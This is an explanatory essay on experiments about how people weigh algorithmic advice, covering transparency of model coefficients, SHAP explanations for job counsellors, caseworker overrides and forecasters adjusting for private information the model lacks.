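The idea came from their third experiment, which had 1,000 new participants and was not designed to test it. To measure weight on advice, the researchers needed a first estimate that the model could not have influenced, so participants priced all twelve apartments before they learned there would be a model. They then went through the apartments again with its predictions. This time, people who saw the coefficients were no worse than those who didn't at correcting the two large errors. They had already looked at each apartment without a formula on the screen, which gave them a chance to notice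 anything odd about it.

The third experiment also differed from the first two in a way that could explain the result. In the first two, people gave their final estimate while looking at their guess of what the model would predict. People who saw the two coefficients could work out that the model would predict about $1.5 million for the three-bathroom apartment, and that number may have pulled their own estimates upwards, an effect called anchoring. People who could not see the coefficients tended to guess too low a prediction, apparently because they assumed the model would lower its price for such an unusual apartment, and their low guesses would have pulled their estimates towards a more sensible price. In the third experiment, the number on the screen was each person's own first estimate, so seeing the coefficients no longer created this disadvantage.

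The fourth experiment removed the guess. Its 800 participants all used the two-input model to price two invented three-bathroom apartments, the one with 726 square feet and another with only 350. Half of them saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices, by about a third of a standard deviation, so anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole explanation. With the warning, estimates improved whether or not people saw the coefficients. The gap between those two groups vanished for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, it shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that the warning removed it is weaker.

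These results support the view that people who saw the coefficients missed something they would have used if they had noticed it. They give weaker support to the claim that the amount of information caused this. The visible two-input model puts only three extra numbers on the screen. If quantity were the problem, people should have been clearly worse at catching the errors with eight coefficients than with two, but the researchers saw no strong effect like this. The visible eight-input model did produce the worst results on the ordinary apartments, but the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data. That model also subtracted money for each additional room, to correct for the overlap between total rooms and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. This might confuse anyone, and someone who took it for a mistake would have had a reason unrelated to overload to deviate from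 the model's estimate.

The formula may also have given people a reason to accept the high price. A participant who works out that three bathrooms make up $1,050,000 of the $1.5 million can account for the price, and may stop asking whether it is reasonable. The warning would have helped here too, by telling her to doubt the part of the sum she had just accepted. The researchers did not record what people looked at or how they reasoned, so their experiments cannot distinguish this explanation from overload.

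Either way, the proposed remedies are worth testing. A second model could flag unusual cases, people could write down an estimate before seeing the advice, and the software could hide the coefficients until somebody asks for them.

### Spare parts and the trouble with a simple rule

People in the apartment experiments failed to correct the model's errors because they followed it too closely. A German research group found that an explanation can also lead people to deviate from advice that is entirely correct. The group had built a tool that helped an equipment manufacturer decide which spare parts to stock. The company explained the method to its planners, who now use the tool in more than 80 countries, because it expected them to follow the recommendations more often if they understood them.

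*The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) tested whether that was likely, using a similar task with 541 undergraduates in an operations management class. Each student packed spare parts for a bicycle repair that would need exactly one of 15 parts. Every part had a weight and a probability of being needed, and the total weight of the selection could not exceed a limit. An algorithm recommended a selection by dividing each part's probability by its weight and packing the parts with the highest ratios first, as long as they fitted. This gave the best possible selection for all 15 sets of parts in the experiment.

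Students who received no explanation of the algorithm adopted its recommendation in full 76.9% of the time. Those who learned how it worked did so 7.6 percentage points less often, and they rated it as less competent and less reliable. Yet in a survey of students in the same class, about 95% had wanted to be told how an algorithm works.

The students who lost confidence may have been right to doubt the rule in general. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the weight limit is 1,000 grams. One part weighs 600 grams and has an 18% chance of being needed, and two others weigh 500 grams each and have a 14% chance each. The rule packs the 600-gram part first because it has the highest ratio of probability to weight. Neither of the others then fits, so the repairer has an 18% chance of carrying the right part. Packing the two 500-gram parts would have given her a 28% chance. A student who spots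 this flaw understands the rule correctly. But if the student then overrides the rule in a case where its answer is already the best one, she has assumed without checking that because the rule can fail, it has failed in this case. The experiment did not record students' reasons, so nobody knows how many of them reasoned this way.

### Forecasts from an average and from a neural network

The group's main experiment, in May 2020, tested whether the reaction depends on how complicated the method is. The 509 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, forecast the demand for ten products. For each one they saw a line chart of demand in ten periods and forecast the eleventh. Then they received an algorithm's forecast and could revise their own. All of them received the same ten forecasts from the algorithm, but Haubitz and colleagues described its method differently to different people:

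- 171 people learned only that an algorithm had made the forecast.
- 171 people learned that it took the average of the previous ten periods.
- 167 people learned that it was a neural network, a model made of many connected calculations, and received an explanation with all the steps needed to reproduce the forecast.

Both descriptions were true, since the researchers had trained a network that gave the same answers as the average. One group without an explanation was enough, because users who weren't told which model they had couldn't tell the two apart by their identical forecasts.

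The group that rated its understanding of the algorithm highest used the advice least. On a seven-point scale, people who learned about the average rated their understanding at 6.4, compared with 4.6 for people who learned about the neural network and 3.7 for people given no explanation. But those who learned about the average gave the advice a weight of only 0.36, compared with 0.56 for the network group and 0.49 for the group with no explanation. Their final forecasts were also 21% less accurate than those of the group with no explanation. Explaining the network did not significantly change accuracy.

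Participants also rated whether the algorithm's complexity was appropriate for the task, from 1 (much less than appropriate) to 7 (much more), with 4 as the right amount. Below 4, each one-point drop in the rating was associated with a fall of about 0.15 in weight on advice. Above 4, weight on advice stayed about level, so people who found the algorithm too complex followed it about as much as people who found its complexity appropriate. In the journal version of the study, *The risk of algorithm transparency*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) call this a plateau curve and conclude that whether a person finds the algorithm too simple matters more than which algorithm it is.

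Perceived simplicity differs from overconfident troubleshooting. The allocator who blamed the snow for last week's poor sales thought she had found a particular number that needed correcting. Someone who dismisses an average as too simple concludes from the description of the method that it cannot be good enough, and may not have found a wrong number or even looked closely at the forecast. Perceived simplicity could also have contributed to the overrides at Tapestry, where the model that allocators could follow was a three-week average.

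In this experiment, the researchers generated demand that fluctuated at random around a constant level, so the average was the best forecast available. Suppose a product's demand has averaged 1,000 units, and in the last three periods it was 900, then 1,100, then 1,300. The rise is chance, but it looks like growth on a chart, and a participant might forecast 1,400. If she learns that the algorithm's 1,000 is just an average, she has an obvious but mistaken objection, that an average ignores the upward trend. With the neural network, she could suppose that its calculation included the rise and gave it little weight for a good reason.

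She was being reasonable, though, because nobody had told her that demand was stable, and the average would have been too low for a product whose sales were growing. Lehmann and colleagues dealt with this in a second experiment in September 2021 by telling participants from the start that demand fluctuated around a constant level. The more complex method was now a statistical test for a trend, which was unnecessary because everyone knew there was none. This time, explaining the average did not significantly reduce how much participants used its advice, and accuracy was about the same in all groups. Participants who still thought the algorithm too simple continued to give it less weight. The two experiments suggest that explaining the average did harm in the first because the method did not match what people believed about the task, and that explaining the task may be as useful as explaining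 the algorithm.

The evidence that perceived simplicity caused people to reject the advice is weaker than the evidence that the explanation did. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but people rated the algorithm's complexity only after making their final forecasts. Someone who rejected the advice for another reason, such as confidence in their own ability to spot trends, could have called the algorithm too simple afterwards to justify the decision.

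The journal version also shows that the average weight was lower because people left their first forecast unchanged more often. Those who learned about the average did this in 42% of decisions, compared with 23% for those given no explanation. The researchers describe this as ignoring the advice, though some of these people may have considered and rejected it.

### Bicycle rentals and permission to adjust

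A more recent preregistered experiment found hardly any effect of showing people how a model works. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. Participants knew the model's six inputs for each hour, such as the temperature and the time of day. They also knew that the model was wrong by 80 bicycles on average, when average demand was 190.

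The model was a generalised additive model, which calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up. The effect of an extra unit of an input can depend on the input's value, unlike in the apartment formula. For example, going from 5°C to 15°C can add more predicted rentals than going from 25°C to 35°C. Each input therefore has a curve instead of a single coefficient, and half of the participants saw these curves before they began.

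The researchers also varied how much people could change the model's predictions. They based this on a 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output even slightly. Some participants chose once between using the model's 20 predictions unchanged and making their own without seeing them. Others had the same choice but could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles if they used the model. A third group saw every prediction and could use it however they liked.

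Permission to adjust raised the share of people who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%. Among people who saw the curves, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not see them, a difference that chance could easily produce. People who saw the curves were wrong by 108.8 bicycles on average and the others by 115.9, which was not a statistically significant difference either (p = 0.09).

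Only 180 people chose whether to use the model, so the absence of a significant effect is not good evidence that there is none. The data are compatible with the curves having changed the share of people who chose the model by anything from a decrease of about 11 percentage points to an increase of about 18. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed. They also suggest that the curves may have had little effect because participants saw them only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and were not required to study them or apply them to a particular hour.

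The study offers a little evidence on whether people can improve on a model they are free to adjust. Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions. The researchers see this as a sign that people were correcting the model's shortcomings, but much of it may be luck. About 165 people could both see and change the predictions. If they had all made small random changes, nearly half would have come out slightly ahead over 20 predictions. People with complete freedom to adjust were off by 100 bicycles on average, and they had been told to expect the model to be off by 80.

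### Why the results are compatible

The results of these experiments seem to conflict on whether showing people how a model works makes them follow it more, less or about the same, partly because the researchers measured different things. Most of Bohlen's participants decided once whether to accept the model, and those who declined never saw a prediction they could override. In the apartment and demand experiments, researchers measured what people did with individual predictions. An explanation might not affect whether someone is willing to use a model but still change how they treat its predictions.

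The quality of the advice also differed. The spare-parts and demand algorithms gave the best answers available, so anyone who moved away from them could expect to do worse. Because that advice contained no large errors, these experiments could not test whether an explanation helps or hinders people in catching one. Only the apartment experiments included cases built to make the model fail. Seeing the rule could therefore lead the same person to dismiss good advice in one case because the rule looks crude, and to accept a bad price in another because she was busy working through the sum.

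It is harder to explain why the two-input apartment formula did not put people off as the ten-period average did, since both are very simple. In the third apartment experiment, participants had no practice comparing the model's predictions with real prices, and those who saw the coefficients still did not give it less weight, so trust learned during practice does not explain the difference well. The formula may have been more acceptable because it contained something participants did not know. Few people could say what a bathroom adds to the price of an apartment on the Upper West Side. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the two coefficients began to make first estimates closer to the model's before it had given its prediction, which suggests that they were learning from the formula. An average of ten points on a chart offers no new information, because anyone can estimate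 it by eye. A person who had already looked at the chart and decided on a higher number could reasonably feel that she had considered the average and improved on it. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

Opposite reactions can also cancel out. In the demand experiment, explaining the average lowered weight on advice by 13 percentage points, and explaining the neural network raised it by 6. Combining the two results would have given a fall of about 3 points, which a study of a few hundred people could miss. The bicycle model, with its six curves, is more complicated than an average and much simpler than a neural network. Its thoroughness may have impressed some participants while others were disappointed that it was so plain, but Bohlen and colleagues did not report asking whether it seemed too simple for the task.

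## Job counsellors shown a factor that contradicted their beliefs

Counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union saw a new list of factors with each prediction, whereas people in the bicycle experiment saw the model's curves once, before they began. For some unemployed graduates, the list contradicted what the counsellors apparently believed about degrees. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) found that counsellors judged these graduates less accurately when they could see the list.

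People who lose their jobs must register with the service to receive financial support. A counsellor then has to rate the risk that the person will be involuntarily unemployed for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors in six job centres had help from a model fitted to past cases. It used 95 inputs and produced a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high. The counsellor could keep or replace the rating, and then scored her confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. The researchers collected the real outcomes in December 2021.

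In three of the centres, 77 counsellors saw only the score and the rating. In the other three, 79 counsellors also saw six factors from SHAP, a feature-attribution method. A high rating came with only the six factors that had raised the person's risk most, a low rating with the six that had lowered it most, and a medium rating with three of each.

### How the researchers found the disagreement

Wan and colleagues inferred the counsellors' beliefs from the centres without explanations, rather than asking the counsellors directly. They used LASSO, a kind of regression that keeps the strongest predictors and drops the rest. They first looked for the facts that best predicted whether the model would rate somebody as high risk. The coefficient was 1.16 for receiving a social integration subsidy, 0.52 for being over 56, and 0.13 for having a college education. The model therefore tended to give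 graduates a higher risk than otherwise similar people, though the link was fairly weak.

A second regression tested which facts predicted whether a counsellor would lower the model's rating, keep it or raise it. College education had a coefficient of 0.46 for lowering the rating and −0.39 for raising it. It was the only fact on which the two regressions clearly pointed in opposite directions, so the researchers concluded that the model linked a degree to higher risk and the counsellors to lower risk.

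The counsellors and the model could both have been right. A degree may help people find work in general, while graduates who register as unemployed may take longer than other registered jobseekers to find a job they will accept.

The second regression measures disagreement with the model, which is not quite the same as belief. A counsellor who thinks a degree should add three points to the risk, when the model adds ten, will also tend to lower graduates' ratings. Something similar seems to have happened with the social integration subsidy, another input. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), an earlier paper on the same experiment, lists the subsidy among the facts that led counsellors to lower ratings, yet in their final ratings counsellors treated it as a strong sign of high risk. They probably thought that it mattered, but less than the model implied.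 The regression also has a mechanical problem, because a counsellor who disagrees with a high rating can only lower it. The safest reading is that counsellors thought better of a graduate's chances than the model did.

### Accuracy with and without the list

The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model rated high. When college was not among the six factors, counsellors who saw the factors were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who did not. When college was among them, the gap was 10.4 points wider. For this comparison, the researchers worked out which candidates in the other three centres would have had college on their list.

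Most of the additional loss came from cases in which the counsellor overrode the high rating. The table adds up the coefficients from Wan and colleagues to show how much less often counsellors were right when they overrode the rating than when they kept it:

| | College not among the six factors | College among the six factors |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellors who did not see the factors | 43 points less often | 16 points less often |
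| Counsellors who saw the factors | 39 points less often | 28 points less often |

Without explanations, counsellors did much better when they overrode the ratings of these graduates than when they overrode other people's. The counsellors may have known something useful about the graduates. This advantage was smaller for counsellors who saw college on the list.

The regression gives only differences in accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the overrides were better or worse than following the model. Overriding a high rating is right only when the model is wrong, so overrides improve on the model if they are right more than half the time. If counsellors without explanations were right on 70% of the high ratings they kept, they would have been right on 54% of their overrides, slightly better than following the model. On the same assumption, counsellors who saw college on the list would have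 been right on 63% of the ratings they kept but only 35% of those they overrode, so their overrides would have been clearly worse than following the model.

Both percentages are lower in the second group, which suggests that counsellors became worse at picking out the graduates about whom the model was wrong. If graduates in those centres had just had more trouble finding work, the high ratings that counsellors kept would have been right more often, and only the overrides would have looked worse. The fall among the kept ratings was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence.

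### One candidate's file

Wan and colleagues think this happens because a factor that contradicts a counsellor's firm belief draws her attention, so she gives less thought to everything else.

In an invented example, a 58-year-old graduate who left her last job by mutual agreement has a 70% risk of long-term unemployment. The average candidate's risk is 40%, and anything above 60% counts as high. For simplicity, the list gives each factor's effect in percentage points: age +12, leaving by mutual agreement +8, time already out of work +5, college education +4, few earlier registrations +3 and the local job centre +2. Factors not shown on the screen lower her risk by 4 points in total.

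The counsellor is sure that degrees help people find work, so the fourth factor looks like a mistake to her, and she changes the rating to medium. She doesn't check whether that factor is large enough to change the rating. Without it, the risk would still be 66%. If the degree subtracted four points instead of adding them, the risk would be 62%, which is still high.

The list may also distract her from facts that are not among the model's inputs. Suppose she sees two graduates with high ratings. One has a final interview next week, and the other can only work mornings because he looks after his father. Without the list, she asks both about their plans and lowers only the first one's rating. With the list, she lowers both ratings because of the degree. Her decision about the first graduate is as good as before, but she is now wrong about the second. Many cases like this would produce the pattern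 in the table, although the researchers did not record what counsellors looked at or asked.

### Confidence

Counsellors who saw college on the list and overrode the rating were 0.16 points less confident, on the five-point scale, than we would expect from the effect of explanations on other overrides. This suggests that they were not troubleshooting in the same overconfident way as the allocator who blamed the snow for weak handbag sales, who became surer of herself once she had found a fault in the calculation. Counsellors who saw college on the list and kept the high rating were about 0.17 points more confident than colleagues who saw no explanations.

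So some counsellors acted on their objection even though they were less sure of it. Perhaps the list made it obvious that they were contradicting the model on a specific point, whereas their colleagues in the other centres had only a general feeling that the rating was too high.

The counsellors may still have been overconfident, because overconfidence depends on how confidence compares with accuracy. The coefficients imply that overrides of graduates' ratings were right 19 percentage points less often when counsellors could see the factors, while confidence in those overrides was only 0.06 points lower on a five-point scale than in the other centres. That scale cannot be converted into a probability, but confidence seems to have fallen by much less than it should have. The counsellors who kept the rating also became more confident without becoming more accurate.

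The 2022 paper looked at how counsellors' confidence changed when the displayed factors agreed with their own priorities. The researchers identified seven facts that most influenced counsellors' final ratings, such as age and the social integration subsidy. The difference in confidence between lists with at least four of these facts and lists with none was 0.28 points larger among counsellors who saw explanations than in the other centres. Nearly all of this came from the lists with none, which lowered confidence by 0.25 points. Lists with four or more raised it by 0.03.

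### How far to trust the result

For technical reasons, the researchers had to assign whole job centres, rather than individual counsellors, to see the factors. Six centres can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even the most extreme result possible in one direction would occur by chance one time in 20. The published significance levels appear to treat thousands of cases as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

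A centre that was worse at rating graduates in particular could explain part of the 10-point loss. For example, one of the three centres might have been in a town where a large employer of graduates had stopped hiring. A centre that was worse at rating everyone would not explain the loss, because the figure compares cases with and without college on the list. The two groups of counsellors were similar in age, education, gender and years of service, but differed in how many candidates they saw each month.

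The loss also appeared in only part of the data. *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), an earlier report from the same project, found that explanations had a negligible effect on overall decision quality and a small positive effect on confidence. The 2024 analysis covered only high ratings and one input that the researchers had found by searching the data. It is good evidence that an average can hide harm to a particular group, but weaker evidence that conflicting factors generally cause such harm.

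The counsellors may have looked worse than they would have in another year, because the twelve months after people registered in the spring of 2020 fell in the pandemic, when optimism about anyone's job prospects was more likely to be wrong. Wan and colleagues limit their conclusion to the period of the trial and accept that a conflict could help when people have information the model lacks. If graduate hiring had recovered after the researchers fitted the model, counsellors who saw a degree listed as raising the risk could have realised that the model was out of date. *Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) found that counsellors in Flanders appeared to have valuable private information about job seekers' prospects.

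The counsellors in the trial had no good way to find out whether they or the model was right about degrees. It takes a year to learn whether a rating was correct, and the service did not give them this feedback. Wan and colleagues recommend showing counsellors where they and the model have each been wrong, and explaining how the researchers trained the model and why it might link a degree to higher risk.

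### Factors that confirm what people already think

An explanation can also do harm when people agree with it. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) had 607 members of the public decide whether to invest money with borrowers from an earlier study. Investors doubled their money if the borrower repaid and lost it otherwise. They saw ten traits of each borrower, including competitiveness, patience and agreeableness. Everyone made ten decisions alone and then 20 with a model's prediction. About half also saw coloured bars showing how much each trait had counted for or against repayment. Finally, everyone decided about the first ten borrowers again without help.

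Investors were already wary of very competitive borrowers, and the bars showed that competitiveness also greatly lowered the model's predictions of repayment. When the model still predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, investors who saw the bars counted competitiveness twice and refused to invest in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for investors who didn't see them. They made the right decision 53.5% of the time, compared with 78.9% for investors without the bars.

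They did this even though the researchers had told them that the model used only the ten traits on the screen. According to the 2021 working paper by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, also titled *Expl(AI)ned*, the model was right about 70% of these borrowers. Investors without the bars were right in 63.1% of their 20 decisions, and investors with them in 57.5%. Both groups relied too much on their own judgement, and the bars increased that reliance. The size of the drop in accuracy may be specific to this experiment, however. All the borrowers came from a pool of 50 people, and the percentages imply that practically every very competitive borrower whom the model expected to repay did so. With other borrowers, some of the same refusals would have been correct.

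The bars also led investors to give competitiveness more weight, and they continued to do so after the bars were gone. At the beginning, they had relied most on agreeableness, which the bars showed hardly affected the model's output. They gave it less weight while they could see the bars, then went back to relying on it as before.

In a second experiment, Bauer and colleagues measured beliefs directly, which Wan and colleagues had been unable to do. They asked 153 people working in the German property industry how much a flat's city, a balcony and the share of Green voters in its district raised or lowered its price per square metre. The participants then priced eight flats and answered the same questions again. Those who saw SHAP values with the model's predictions changed their answers by €299 on average, compared with €165 for those who saw only predictions and €166 for those with no help.

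When people were confident that a feature raised the price, a SHAP value that confirmed this influenced them about three times as much as one that contradicted it. People who were unsure treated the two more evenly. If the counsellors were similar, those most certain that a degree helps would have been the least likely to learn from a list that contradicted them.

The property experts applied what they did learn too widely. The SHAP values came from Frankfurt and Cologne, where a high share of Green voters added about €650 per square metre to the predicted price and a low share subtracted about €610. Participants then priced one flat in Chemnitz, an eastern city with a very different market. If the district had few Green voters, those who had seen SHAP values priced the flat at €3,140 on average, compared with €5,141 for those who had seen only predictions. If it had many, the averages were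 €6,092 and €4,600, respectively. The SHAP group's prices were not significantly less accurate. Each person priced only one flat in Chemnitz, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

### Overrides without a list of factors

More recent evidence from Sweden shows that caseworkers can make outcomes worse by overriding a model even when they see none of its factors. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service in 2022. An algorithm recommended that people either look for work on their own or join a support programme. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score behind it. The booking system assigned people to caseworkers more or less at random, so Rambjer could estimate what would have happened if caseworkers had always followed the algorithm.

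Among people whom caseworkers left to search alone, the share who found work was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the algorithm. Caseworkers were therefore worse than the algorithm at reserving support for those who needed it most, and only a fifth of them did better than it. The study did not test explanations, but it suggests that decisions at the job centres without SHAP factors are a poor benchmark for good judgement.

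When Swedish caseworkers overrode a recommendation because they thought someone had a good chance of finding work, the people they chose found work more often than a random selection would have. Bad predictions were therefore probably not the whole problem. Caseworkers may have had other aims, such as giving places to those who would benefit most from a programme, but Rambjer finds that their overrides also reduced employment overall.

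Rambjer could examine this group because the Swedish service made caseworkers record a reason when they overrode certain recommendations. If the counsellors in the earlier trial had recorded their reasons too, the researchers could have checked whether those who lowered a graduate's rating did so because of the degree.

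## Forecasters told which inputs the model uses

The counsellors' lists showed which facts had moved a candidate's score, but not which facts the model never used. Anyone trying to improve on a model needs to know what it leaves out. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that a single sentence about this made people's forecasts considerably more accurate. Their experiments, which date from a 2022 working paper, are among the most favourable to showing people a model's inputs, although the task was much simpler than most jobs.

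### One product, two numbers

Participants predicted the demand for a series of products. For each product they saw two numbers, A and B, and the researchers generated demand from this formula:

demand = 131 + 1.6 × A + 0.75 × B + random noise

An algorithm also predicted demand, using only A. B helped to predict demand, but only the participants had it, so it was private information.

How much this information helped depended on the product. When A is 50, the algorithm predicts 131 + 80 = 211, which would be right if B were zero, because the algorithm ignores B. The prediction is only 3 units too low when B is 4 and expected demand is 214, but 75 units too low when B is 100 and expected demand is 286.

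The best forecast is the algorithm's figure plus 0.75 for each unit of B. Balakrishnan and colleagues suspected that people instead average their own estimate with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm the same weight whether or not they know something important that it lacks. They call this naive advice weighting.

Suppose a participant's first estimate is 240 and her weight on advice is 0.3. Her final answer is then

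0.7 × 240 + 0.3 × 211 = 231.3

The table shows how far off she would be for each value of B. A careful participant would make a different first estimate for each product, but using the same one simplifies the comparison.

| | B = 4 | B = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected demand | 214 | 286 |
| Error of the algorithm's 211 | 3 | 75 |
| Error of her first estimate, 240 | 26 | 46 |
| Error of her final answer, 231.3 | 17.3 | 54.7 |

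When B is 4, she relied too much on her own judgement and should have copied the algorithm's figure. When B is 100, she would have done better to keep her first estimate of 240, although that was also too low. No average of her estimate and the algorithm's 211 could have reached the right answer of 286. She would have needed to give the algorithm's figure a weight of about −1.6, which many researchers would record as zero.

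Telling the forecaster to trust the algorithm more would improve her forecast when B is 4 but make it worse when B is 100, so she needs to tell the two kinds of product apart.

### Why no single weight works

Averaging is often a good habit. If two people have seen the same sales figures and each guess how many coats a shop will sell, their random errors partly cancel out. It works less well when one of them lacks an important fact, because the average then contains only part of that fact's effect. Suppose the participant's first estimate is exactly right. A weight of 0.3 on the algorithm turns it into

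0.7 × (131 + 1.6A + 0.75B) + 0.3 × (131 + 1.6A) = 131 + 1.6A + 0.525B

She has counted A in full, but B at only 70% of its value.

First estimates are rarely exactly right, which is a reason to give the algorithm some weight. Suppose hers are right on average but typically off by s units, while the algorithm is off by g units because it lacks B. The weight that makes her average squared error as small as possible is

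best weight = s² / (s² + g²)

If s is 26, the best weight is 0.99 when B is 4, about 0.5 when B is 35, and 0.11 when B is 100. (The last figure is not negative, as it was in the example above, because she has to choose the weight without knowing whether her first estimate is too high or too low.)

If half of the products have a B of 4 and half have a B of 100, the best constant weight is about 0.19. With that weight, her typical error is 23.3 units, excluding unpredictable noise. Choosing the best weight for each product would reduce this error to 17.5 units. Adding 0.75 × B to the algorithm's figure would eliminate it, so even ideal averaging is much less accurate than adding the missing information.

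### One sentence about the algorithm

In the first experiment, 359 people predicted the demand for 20 products. Balakrishnan and colleagues found the expected bias towards a constant weight, and estimated that it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

The second experiment had 521 participants. Some of them read a sentence saying that the algorithm used only A. They did not learn how it turned A into a prediction, so this was input disclosure in its purest form. It reduced prediction error by 25%. These are the approximate median weights that people gave the algorithm:

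| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Products for which B hardly mattered | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Products for which B mattered a lot | 0.28 | 0.18 |

Even people who did not read the sentence gave the algorithm a little less weight for products where B mattered a lot than for the other products. This difference was three times as large among people who read the sentence.

The sentence raised one median weight and lowered the other, so averaging them would hide most of the change. With equal numbers of both kinds of product, the average would have gone from 0.325 to 0.315. A study that finds no change in average reliance may therefore have missed that people got better at choosing when to rely on the model.

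When B hardly matters, the algorithm is almost exactly right and the best weight is close to 1, so a weight of 0.45 is still far too low. In the example with B = 4, expected demand is 214, and raising the weight from 0.37 to 0.45 changes the final answer from about 229 to 227. About half of the participant's own error remains.

By rough arithmetic, the sentence probably helped more by stopping people from abandoning what they knew than by stopping them from sticking to bad guesses. When B hardly matters, a person keeps a share of her own error equal to one minus the weight she gives the algorithm. That share fell from 63% to 55%, or by about an eighth. When B matters a lot and her first estimate is roughly right, her error is mainly that weight multiplied by the algorithm's shortfall. The weight fell from 0.28 to 0.18, which cut this error by more than a third.

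This makes sense because a participant who learns that the algorithm uses only A knows that it has missed a B of 100, but does not learn that it handles A better than she does. When B is 4, she has no new reason to think that her 240 is worse than the algorithm's 211, unless she also has evidence of the algorithm's accuracy.

"Naive" may be a little unfair to the people who did not read the sentence, because they could not be sure that B was private information. If the algorithm had used B, a prediction of 211 for a product with a B of 100 would have been evidence that B did not matter much, and it would have been sensible to move their forecasts towards that prediction. A very attentive participant could have noticed that products with similar values of A received similar predictions even when B differed widely, but few people are likely to work that out while forecasting.

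Balakrishnan and colleagues also tried disclosing the algorithm's training data and found no benefit, possibly because such information mostly helps people judge how good an algorithm is overall. It might lead them to trust every prediction a little more or less, but it does not help them decide which ones to change.

Information about training data can be more useful when it concerns the case at hand. *Warnings and Endorsements*, a later study supported by Harvard Business School, looked at outliers, cases outside the range of the model's training data. Its two interventions, used together, brought people's answers 49% closer to the best possible prediction. The red warning about apartments with unusual combinations of bedrooms and bathrooms worked similarly, because it appeared when people needed to doubt the model.

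### Asking only for the adjustment

In their third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to get participants to stop averaging by encouraging them to use only their private information when deciding how far to depart from the algorithm. Prediction error fell by 34%, compared with 25% from the sentence alone, though the two figures come from different experiments.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposed an earlier version of this idea. Companies usually ask forecasters for a full forecast, but the paper suggests asking instead for a "private information adjustment", meaning how much the algorithm's figure should change to account for things the forecaster knows and the algorithm does not use.

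Suppose the participant has only a rough idea of what B is worth. When B is 100, she says the algorithm should add 65 instead of 75, so the forecast of 276 is 10 units too low. When B is 4, she says 5 instead of 3, so the forecast of 216 is 2 units too high. Both forecasts are much better than the 231.3 she reached by averaging. She may be bad at judging the effect of A, but that no longer affects the forecast because she isn't asked about it.

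*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proves a version of this for companies that feed people's answers into an algorithm. In its simplified models, the adjustment is a more useful answer than the full forecast because people make random errors. If a forecaster made none, she could give either answer, since the company knows A and could subtract its effect from her forecast to recover what she knew about B. If she is inconsistent, the subtraction also leaves behind her mistakes about A, which the company would take for private information.

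Forecasters can answer the new question only if they know which inputs the algorithm uses. The method also doesn't check the reason for an adjustment. The allocator who blamed snow for weak handbag sales could write "+2 for the snow" on such a form and still be wrong about how many customers had stayed at home. Her manager would at least know what she had added and why, and could compare it with the other shops' sales.

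### Counting an input twice

Forecasters who average their own estimate with the model's give too little weight to information that only they have. People can also give too much weight to facts the model already uses. For example, a loan officer might raise a risk estimate because of missed payments that are already included in the score. Knowing which inputs the model uses helps prevent this double counting.

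A person who knows exactly which inputs the model uses can still make a subtler version of the mistake. In the formula above, the algorithm's prediction includes none of B's effect. But if products with a high A also tend to have a high B, so that B is typically 0.4 × A, a model fitted to past demand using A alone will predict 1.9 more units of demand for each unit of A, not 1.6. The additional 0.3 is the effect of the B that usually comes with each unit of A (0.4 × 0.75).

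For a product with an A of 50, this model predicts 131 + 95 = 226. If B is 30, expected demand is 131 + 80 + 22.5 = 233.5, so the right adjustment is 7.5. A forecaster who knows that the model does not use B, and that B adds 0.75 per unit, will add the full 22.5 and get 248.5, which is 15 units too high. The model's prediction already includes, in effect, the typical B for this product, which is 20, so only the other 10 units of B require an adjustment.

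The loan officer could make the same mistake with savings. Her bank's model does not use them, but it does use missed payments, and people with savings probably miss fewer. The score would then already reflect some of the benefit of having savings. Being told, correctly, that the model does not use savings could lead her to lower the risk too far.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes this neglect of overlapping information, or correlation neglect, in a mathematical theory of when AI advice improves or worsens decisions. Radiologists also failed to allow for the overlap between their own information and an AI's predictions in research by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, which is quoted in *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

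### Celebrities and supermarket promotions

Supply chain forecasters often begin with a statistical forecast of ordinary sales, then add their own estimate of a promotion's effect. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal (2019), in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, point out that forecasters can then count the same influence twice. Suppose past promotions raised sales by 50% on average, and a forecaster hears that a celebrity will lead the next campaign. She may raise her estimate well above 50%. But if some of the earlier campaigns also had celebrities, the average already includes part of that effect.

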